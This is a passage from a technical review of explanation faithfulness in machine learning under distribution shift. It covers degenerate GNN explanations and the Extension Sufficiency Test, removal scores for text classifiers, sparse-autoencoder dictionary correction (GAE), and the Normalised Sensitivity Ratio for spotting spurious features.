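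A score should also be compared with a baseline. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen et al., 2023) compared explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. One model classified every graph in a motif dataset correctly, but removing its explanation changed the model's prediction in only 1% of cases, while removing a random subgraph changed it in 50%.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes to score explanation methods by how much training a GNN on their subgraphs improves its accuracy under shift. Guiding a GNN with the true causal subgraphs did improve this accuracy, and the resulting models were highly faithful to those subgraphs. But the score measures how well an explanation matches the stable cause, so a faithful explanation of a model that relies on the background would get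 a low score.

Perfect faithfulness is not always a sensible goal either. Some GNNs are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Deleting any edge changes the output at least slightly, so the only strictly sufficient explanation of a graph's label is the entire graph. For a single node's label, it is everything within message-passing range of that node. Azzolin and colleagues point out that such explanations are the same whatever the network has learned. A useful explanation of an injective network has to leave out small effects. Models that select a subgraph can avoid this problem in principle, because the classifier can be injective on R and depend only on R.

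### Subgraphs that only encode the answer

A model can also have a perfectly accurate classifier that uses only R and still give an explanation unrelated to its reasoning. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes, labelled by which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The detector counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier maps green to one label and violet to the other.

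The selected node encodes the label, as "bottle" and "the" do in the beer reviews. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such degenerate explanations can be optimal for five kinds of subgraph model, including GSAT, even though these models' training objectives include terms meant to produce good explanations. The proof assumes that the label is a fixed function of the graph, the detector gives only extreme scores, and every graph contains a suitable set of uninformative nodes.

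The red and blue example also shows that a model's predictions can be invariant even when the explanation is not faithful. The detector's count is the true cause of the label, so the model would remain accurate in any environment where the labelling rule held. Proposition 5 does not apply because the selected node leaves out the part of the graph that determines the label.

To test whether existing measures could detect the problem, the researchers trained three models to highlight irrelevant nodes, such as background regions in pictures of digits or punctuation in sentences. The models were usually about as accurate as normally trained ones. The accuracy of one model, DIR, rose from 42% to 95% on the digits, which suggests that encoding the answer in the highlighted nodes can make training easier.

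The measures often failed to detect the deception. For example, a graph might have six red nodes, four blue nodes and a green node that the model highlights as its explanation. Deleting edges does not change the numbers of red and blue nodes. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which is a tie, so the detector selects green again. The explanation would therefore count as sufficient under both tests. But deleting only three red nodes leaves blue in the majority and reverses the prediction.

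The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) looks for partial deletions of this kind. It considers every graph G′ that contains R and lies within the original graph G, and reports the largest change in the prediction:

EST = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(prediction for G, prediction for G′),

where d measures the difference between two predictions. There are far too many such graphs to check them all, so the researchers tried 50 changes per graph for each measure. The table gives the percentage of the deliberately misleading explanations that each one rejected, as a range over the three models.

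| Data | Delete whole background | Delete random edges | Swap background | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

EST was the most consistent, although swapping the background worked slightly better on molecules. EST still failed to reject about half of the explanations on the red and blue nodes, but its rejection rate there rose to about 65% with more changes per graph.

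Degenerate explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation when the researchers encouraged small explanations. One model, SMGNN, classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting the background, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. DIR, limited to 1% of the nodes, reached 98% accuracy on the red and blue graphs while highlighting green and violet nodes. GSAT mostly highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2% of its explanations.

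An explanation method can have a low rejection rate without being informative. On the sentences, GSAT highlighted every word, so EST had nothing left to delete and rejected none of GSAT's explanations. EST can detect missing evidence but not superfluous evidence. It can also reject a faithful explanation if the model's answer changes only because deleting nodes produced a very unusual graph.

### What carries over to LaCIM

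LaCIM also has two parts, although it does not select a subgraph. Its label predictor uses only s, just as a classifier with hard scores uses only R, so the scene can affect the prediction only through s. However, the search that infers s uses the whole picture, so it corresponds to the detector. If a new scene changes the inferred s enough, the prediction changes too, even if the label predictor is exactly right.

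For pictures, though, it matters how the scene changes. Suppose light reflected from the scene also falls on the animal, so that

x₁ = s + 0.3 z + noise, x₂ = z + noise,

where x₁ stands for the animal's pixels and x₂ for the background's. The best reproduction has z = x₂ and s = x₁ − 0.3 x₂. If the scene itself changes and z rises by 1, then x₁ rises by 0.3 and x₂ by 1, and the inferred s stays the same. If someone edits only the background pixels and raises x₂ by 1, the inferred s falls by 0.3.

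A test that edited pixels would therefore show that the prediction depends on the background, which the model uses to correct for the reflected light. A faithful heat map would have to include the background even though the prediction is invariant to real changes of scene. The equivalent of Proposition 5 for LaCIM has to concern changes in z that pass through the process that generates the picture. Sun and colleagues describe pasting animals into new scenes as equivalent to an intervention on the latent factors, but in this example it would not be, because a pasted animal keeps the light of its old scene.

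The search can also let z affect the inferred s, much as a soft mask lets through some of what it should remove. With penalties of 0.25 on the squares of s and z, and the minus signs that Sun and colleagues' formula evidently should have, the inferred s rises by about 0.65 when the true s rises by 1, and by about 0.07 when z rises by 1. A large enough change of scene could therefore reverse a prediction.

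Degenerate codes are harder to build into LaCIM, because s has to help reproduce the picture as well as predict the label. But the decoder might ignore one of the numbers in s, and during training an encoder could store a guess based on the grass in that number. If the search then starts from an encoder's proposal, as in Sun and colleagues' appendix, it is unlikely to change the number much, and the label predictor will use the guess. Starting the search from several random points would reveal this, because the number, and possibly the prediction, would then depend on the starting point.

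## Explaining a fixed model on unfamiliar data

Developers often add an explanation to a model they have already trained and do not plan to change. When the model is applied to data from a new environment, the explanation may be wrong about which features the model depends on. The explanation may also be accurate while the model depends on a spurious feature, as when a heat map correctly highlights the grass behind a dog. A better explanation method may fix the first problem, but it will not stop a classifier from using grass. Retraining the classifier may do that, though its heat map can still be misleading.

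### Removal scores on reviews from another source

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested whether explanations of text classifiers become less faithful in new environments. They used two groups of three datasets. One group contained single sentences about films (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews, all labelled positive or negative. The other contained Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, labelled negative, neutral or positive. They trained the language model BERT on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other two in the same group, which gave 12 tests in a new environment.

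Five attribution methods scored each word's importance. One used BERT's attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word. Another, scaled attention, multiplied those weights by their gradients. The other three (input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift) used gradients or internal activations. A random ranking of the words served as a baseline.

Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class given the full text, R the highest-ranked words, and D the drop in that probability when a blank input replaces the text. The two removal tests, rearranged slightly, are

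normalized comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R)) / D,

normalized sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R alone)) / D.

Higher scores are better for both, unlike the sufficiency score defined at the start. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged the results for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

They expected the scores to fall in new environments, but many rose. The table shows part of the results for the model trained on Yelp.

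| Test data | Comprehensiveness: random, DeepLift | Sufficiency: random, scaled attention |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.32 |
| SST | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.45 |
| IMDB | 0.19, 0.23 | 0.18, 0.34 |

DeepLift seemed to become more faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but so did the random ranking, and DeepLift's lead stayed at 0.04. On SST, scaled attention's sufficiency rose from 0.32 to 0.45, while its lead over the random ranking fell from 0.09 to 0.04. The random ranking's comprehensiveness rose in ten of the 12 tests in new environments. Some methods did worse than random. When the model trained on instrument reviews classified pantry reviews, the random ranking scored 0.27, DeepLift 0.25 and plain attention 0.22.

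One possible reason is the division by D. Suppose a blank input gets a probability of 50%, and removing a few random words always lowers the probability by 5 points. If a familiar review gets 95%, the score is 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. If an unfamiliar one gets only 75%, the score is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. The score almost doubles even though removing the words lowers the probability by the same amount.

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method in a new environment only if it beats the random ranking there. Scaled attention beat the random ranking in every test. Compared with familiar data, its lead in comprehensiveness was larger in six of the 12 tests, smaller in five and the same in one, so the results don't show that its explanations generally become less faithful after a shift.

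The baseline also cannot show whether a strange explanation comes from the explainer or the model. For the instrument review "Work great and sound good", scaled attention highlighted mostly "Work great" in the model trained on pantry reviews, but "sound good" in the models trained on instruments and music. The pantry model's explanation may be accurate, because a model trained only on grocery reviews has had little chance to learn that "sound good" is praise.

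Changing the model can also change the scores. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, used the same datasets and attribution methods, but trained the classifier to be less sensitive to small changes in its input and to match its attention to integrated gradients. For the model trained on SST and tested on Yelp, the sufficiency of scaled attention fell from 0.56 to 0.51, but the random score fell further, from 0.32 to 0.24, so the lead over random grew slightly. Any improvement comes from combining a new model with an old explainer, so it would not help someone who has to explain the original model.

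Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested select-then-predict models, which classify a text from a few selected words. In nine of the 12 new-environment tests, HardKuma, which trains its selector and predictor together, was not significantly less accurate than a comparable full-text model. The same was true of FRESH, which selects words by attribution, in five of the 12 tests with its two best attribution methods. Each model was run only five times, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally accurate. Some gaps were large. HardKuma trained on Yelp had an F1 score of 73.3 on IMDB, compared with 84.5 for the full-text model. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, HardKuma scored higher than the full-text model (47.2 compared with 41.0), but both scores are poor for a two-way task.

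The removal scores also did not indicate which attribution method would give the most accurate FRESH model. Accuracy seldom correlated significantly with either score. This is not very surprising, because the scores measure how much the original model depends on the selected words, while FRESH trains a new classifier on them.

### Three criteria, three preferred explanations

Even with a random baseline, how an explanation is judged depends on the criterion. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a model that has four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations, each assigning an importance to every feature. Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's assigned importance and the drop in score when only that feature is off. The removal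 tests treat each explanation's two most important features as the rationale and use the unnormalized scores, so lower sufficiency is better here.

| Assigned importance | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The explanation in the top row gives the exact effect of each individual feature, but it has the worst sufficiency because its top two features contribute almost nothing without the others, and the model's score is 1 with only those two on.

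None of the three measurements is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a list of highlighted words doesn't specify one. The list could mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it. Whoever tests the explanation has to decide which inputs to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons.

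One application is to the letters that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, a common attribution method, split the joint effect equally, so each of the two interacting factors gets 2. A letter with two reasons would then name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. If the record of credit use was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

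The comparison also needs a reference applicant whose values replace the real ones. Shanklin and colleagues favour someone close to the approval threshold, because the letter should explain why the applicant fell short. After a distribution shift, the tester must decide whether to take the replacement values from the training environment or the new one. This choice can change the result, as it did for the graph models.

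### Dictionaries of internal features

Attribution methods usually explain a prediction in terms of the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes what happens inside the network. At a given layer, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, represents each token as a list h of 768 numbers, called activations. The SAE's encoder turns h into a much longer list z, almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the original:

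ĥ = W z + b.

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W is the direction in which that feature moves the activations. Together, the columns form a dictionary. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. A transcoder has the same form, but it reconstructs the output of one of the network's processing steps from that step's input.

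Even on familiar data, it is hard to tell which of these features matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features and applied three attribution methods to it. They also changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how this shifted the model's output between "wonderful" and "awful". The attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at 0.28 at most. They did not reliably predict the direction of the effects.

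Agreement between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. Part of the mismatch may arise because the attribution methods explained the small classifier, while the interventions acted on GPT-2. The attributions could be faithful to the classifier and still be wrong about GPT-2.

### The geometry of the faithfulness gap

An SAE learns its dictionary from one collection of text, but people may use it on another. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that unfamiliar text moves the network's activations away from the directions that the dictionary covers, so the SAE no longer fits them even though neither it nor the language model has changed.

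To measure this, they compute the matrix M = E[h hᵀ], the average product of every pair of activations. Its r leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the activations are largest on average, and they span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. Let Π_new be the projection onto the active subspace of the new data, and Π_dec the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

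Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖_F = √(2 Σ sin² θ_i),

where θ_i are the angles between the two subspaces and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is zero if the subspaces coincide and at most √(2r).

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits the gap for an explainer that matches the active subspace of its training data exactly:

Δ ≤ (2/γ_train) · ‖M_new − M_train‖_F.

Here γ_train is the difference between the r-th eigenvalue of M_train and the next one. If the two are almost equal, a small change in the data can rotate the subspace by a large angle.

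The other bound concerns L(Π), the average squared length of the part of the new activations that a projection discards:

(γ_new/2) Δ² ≤ L(Π_dec) − L(Π_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²,

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new. The middle expression is the loss that a better choice of r directions could avoid.

Suppose there are two activations, with an average square of 4 in the horizontal direction and 1 in the vertical, and the dictionary keeps one direction (r = 1). New text rotates this pattern by 30 degrees. The gap is √2 · sin 30°, or 0.71, and the bound from the change in M is 1.41. The avoidable loss is 0.75, which here equals both of its bounds. If the new text had instead doubled both average squares without rotating the pattern, M would have changed but the gap would have been zero.

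However, the bounds apply to the size of the activations, and a large activation may not affect the output. Suppose the rest of the network in this example uses only the vertical activation. Before the shift, a dictionary that keeps only the horizontal direction has a gap of zero, but it leaves out everything the prediction depends on.

Lim and colleagues measured the gap for three kinds of new text: web pages from after the language model's training, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false statements. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31. GPT-2's transcoder had a gap of 5.89 on its training data, 6.17 on recent web pages, 9.79 on filings and 9.97 on the prompts. For GPT-2's SAE, the gap was already 9.76 on the training data, and it reached only 10.98 on new text. By this measure, the SAE already fitted the training data badly, so rotation explains much less of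 its gap after a shift.

### Correcting the dictionary

Lim and colleagues' correction, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes the decoder but not the encoder, so a given text activates the same features as strongly as before. GAE needs a few thousand unlabelled examples of the new activations.

GAE first rotates the dictionary into the new active subspace. Many rotations would do this, and it picks the one that leaves the dictionary closest to the original. The result, W̃, has a gap of zero apart from sampling error. GAE then refits the decoder to the new activations by minimizing

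average ‖h − Wz − b‖² + λ_geom ‖(I − Π_new)W‖² + λ_pres ‖W − W̃‖².

The terms penalize poor reconstruction, directions outside the new subspace and departures from the rotated dictionary. Both steps have exact solutions, so GAE needs no gradual training. With its settings already chosen, GAE took half a second for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, a larger language model. Retraining an explainer took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and four hours for Pythia-1.4B.

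The main test measures how far the language model's raw score for a target token, ℓ, falls without the 32 top-ranked features:

nComp = (ℓ − ℓ without 32 features) / |ℓ − ℓ without any features|.

The table gives nComp for the original explainer, the best of five alternatives in each test, and GAE.

| Model and new text | Transcoder: original, best alternative, GAE | SAE: original, best alternative, GAE |
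|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recent web pages | 1.02, 1.48, 1.49 | 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 1.03, 1.54, 1.62 | 0.67, 0.80, 0.81 |
| GPT-2, misleading prompts | 0.74, 0.92, 0.96 | 1.13, 1.28, 1.30 |
| Pythia, recent web pages | 1.09, 1.32, 1.35 | 1.54, 1.68, 1.68 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 0.83, 1.30, 1.65 | 1.69, 1.85, 1.95 |
| Pythia, misleading prompts | 1.02, 1.53, 1.69 | 1.43, 1.88, 1.89 |

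GAE scored highest in 11 of the 12 comparisons and trailed by 0.004 in the other. Most of its leads are small, and on the much larger Llama-3.1-8B it raised the original score only from 0.789 to 0.794. Lim and colleagues also chose GAE's settings separately for each kind of text, partly by nComp on held-out examples of that text. This gave GAE some advantage in the comparisons, which also use nComp.

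A higher nComp may not mean a more faithful explanation. Many values exceed 1, so removing 32 features lowered the token's score more than removing all of them did. Both terms of the fraction also come from running the model on the explainer's reconstruction. A decoder that makes the reconstruction depend more heavily on a few features can therefore raise nComp without describing the original activations any better.

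The tests also lack a random baseline, which would make the original transcoder's scores easier to interpret. On unseen text from the training corpus, its nComp was 1.01 for GPT-2 and 0.75 for Pythia. It scored lower on new text in only one of the six tests, GPT-2 with misleading prompts, and always scored higher for Pythia. Taken literally, these figures would mean that most shifts made the transcoder more faithful. GAE also raised nComp on the familiar text, to 1.11 and 0.82, so some of its benefit does not depend on a shift between environments.

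The evidence on reconstruction is more direct. Lim and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with the transcoder's version and measured the change in the model's next-token loss. On the misleading prompts, GAE reduced this change from 0.047 to 0.001, so the model behaved almost as it would have without the replacement. This test doesn't measure whether the top features are the right ones, but a transcoder that changes the loss less is a better starting point for explaining the model.

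### Closing the gap without restoring faithfulness

Lim and colleagues also tried each step of GAE separately on the GPT-2 transcoder with misleading prompts:

| Correction | Faithfulness gap | nComp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone removed the faithfulness gap, but nComp fell by 40%. Refitting alone left most of the gap, yet nComp rose. Despite its name, the faithfulness gap therefore measures the distance between subspaces, not faithfulness.

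This is because a subspace doesn't determine which direction each feature should point in. Suppose one feature should push the activations north and another east. A dictionary that swaps the two still covers the same plane, so its gap is zero, but the reconstruction moves east whenever the "north" feature is active. The refit finds the directions that suit the new activations, while GAE's rotation stays as close as possible to the old dictionary.

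A gap of zero can also occur alongside good scores. For GPT-2's SAE, Lim and colleagues selected rotation without a refit for all three kinds of text, and the table of main scores contains these results. This rotation used 512 of the 768 possible directions, compared with 32 for the transcoder on the misleading prompts, so it discarded much less.

They illustrate GAE with a prompt whose next word should be "American". Three features together pushed GPT-2 away from words for nationalities under the original dictionary (a score of −0.55) and towards them under GAE (1.39). The second result looks more sensible, but that is a judgement of plausibility, and they had picked the three features for their effect under GAE. When they chose nationality features with the original dictionary and tested them on new prompts, the average score rose only from 1.31 to 1.39 under GAE.

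GAE corrects only the explainer, so a language model that relied on a spurious phrase would remain as fragile as before.

### Sensitivity ratios across environments

*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) addresses trained models that rely on spurious features. Its example is a hospital's readmission model that uses the day of the week because severe cases happened to be concentrated at weekends. The goal is to find such features without retraining the model or knowing how it works inside.

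Their method needs data from several environments, one of which serves as a reference. For feature j in environment e, it replaces each value of the feature with a random value from the reference environment and records the average absolute change in the model's output, C_j(e). The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio is

NSR_j = variance of C_j(e) / (mean of C_j(e))²,

taken over all environments except the reference. The idea is that the model's sensitivity to a cause stays constant, giving a ratio of zero, while its sensitivity to a spurious feature changes as that feature's distribution moves.

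For a linear model with weight w_j on the feature,

C_j(e) = |w_j| · (average distance between a value from e and one from the reference).

Suppose a spurious feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every environment, and its mean is 0 in the reference environment, 1 in a second and 2 in a third. Its average distances from the reference values are 1.40 and 2.10, so its NSR is about 0.04. A cause that has the feature's reference distribution in all three environments has an average distance of 1.13 both times, so its NSR is 0.

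The weight cancels out, which Vlontzos and colleagues present as an advantage because the ratio detects a spurious feature even if its weight is small. But it also means that for a linear model, NSR contains no information about the model except that the weight isn't zero. A feature with a weight of 10 and one with a weight of 0.001 get the same ratio, and anyone could calculate that ratio from the data alone. So NSR doesn't measure how much a model relies on a feature, though C_j(e), before the division, comes closer.

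The ratio separates causes from spurious features only if the causes have the same distribution in every environment. This assumption is much stronger than that of LaCIM or IRM, which allow causes to become more or less common as long as their link to the label stays the same. Suppose a risk factor always has the same effect on a disease but occurs in 20% of patients at the reference hospital, 40% at another and 60% at a third. The average distances are 0.44 and 0.56, so NSR is above zero and the method would wrongly classify the risk factor as spurious. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for shifts such as differences in equipment or laboratory batches.

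The opposite error, treating a non-causal feature as a cause, is also possible. If each photographer in the opening example takes as many pictures of dogs as of cats, half of each collection shows grass, even though the second photographer reverses the link between grass and dogs. If a model uses only the background, replacing a picture's background with one from the first collection changes the prediction half the time, whichever collection the picture came from. With more photographers like these, NSR would be zero, and grass would pass as a cause. Colour in Colored MNIST would pass for the same reason.

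Vlontzos and colleagues give two further cases in which the ratio fails even when their assumption about causes holds. With two environments, only one remains after setting aside the reference. The variance of a single number is zero, so every feature looks causal. With three environments, a spurious feature also looks causal if its average is 0 in the reference and 1 and −1 in the other two. Both are at a distance of 1 from the reference, so the model is equally sensitive in both and the variance is again zero.

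In simulations of the symmetric case, NSR ranked spurious features above causes 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A version of IRM's penalty, applied to one feature at a time, always ranked them correctly. With averages of −1, 1 and 1, NSR always ranked them correctly and the IRM penalty did so 87% of the time. Adding environments doesn't help if they are all equally far from the reference, but changing the reference can. In the symmetric case, using the environment with an average of 1 as the reference gives distances of 2 and 1. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying every reference and keeping the highest ratio.

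NSR is also hard to measure when the shift is small, because it shrinks with the fourth power of the shift. Halving a small shift divides the ratio by 16, and it soon becomes too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The results on real data are weak. For a bike-sharing dataset with 12 features, Vlontzos and colleagues classed eight as causes and checked how many of the seven features ranked as most causal were among those eight. The best versions of NSR reached an average precision of 0.75, but a random ranking would average 0.67. They counted temperature as a cause, although its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments, which breaks the assumption that causes keep the same distribution. On a wine-quality dataset, where six of the 11 features counted as causes, precision was between 0.50 and 0.57, compared with an average of 0.55 for a random ranking.
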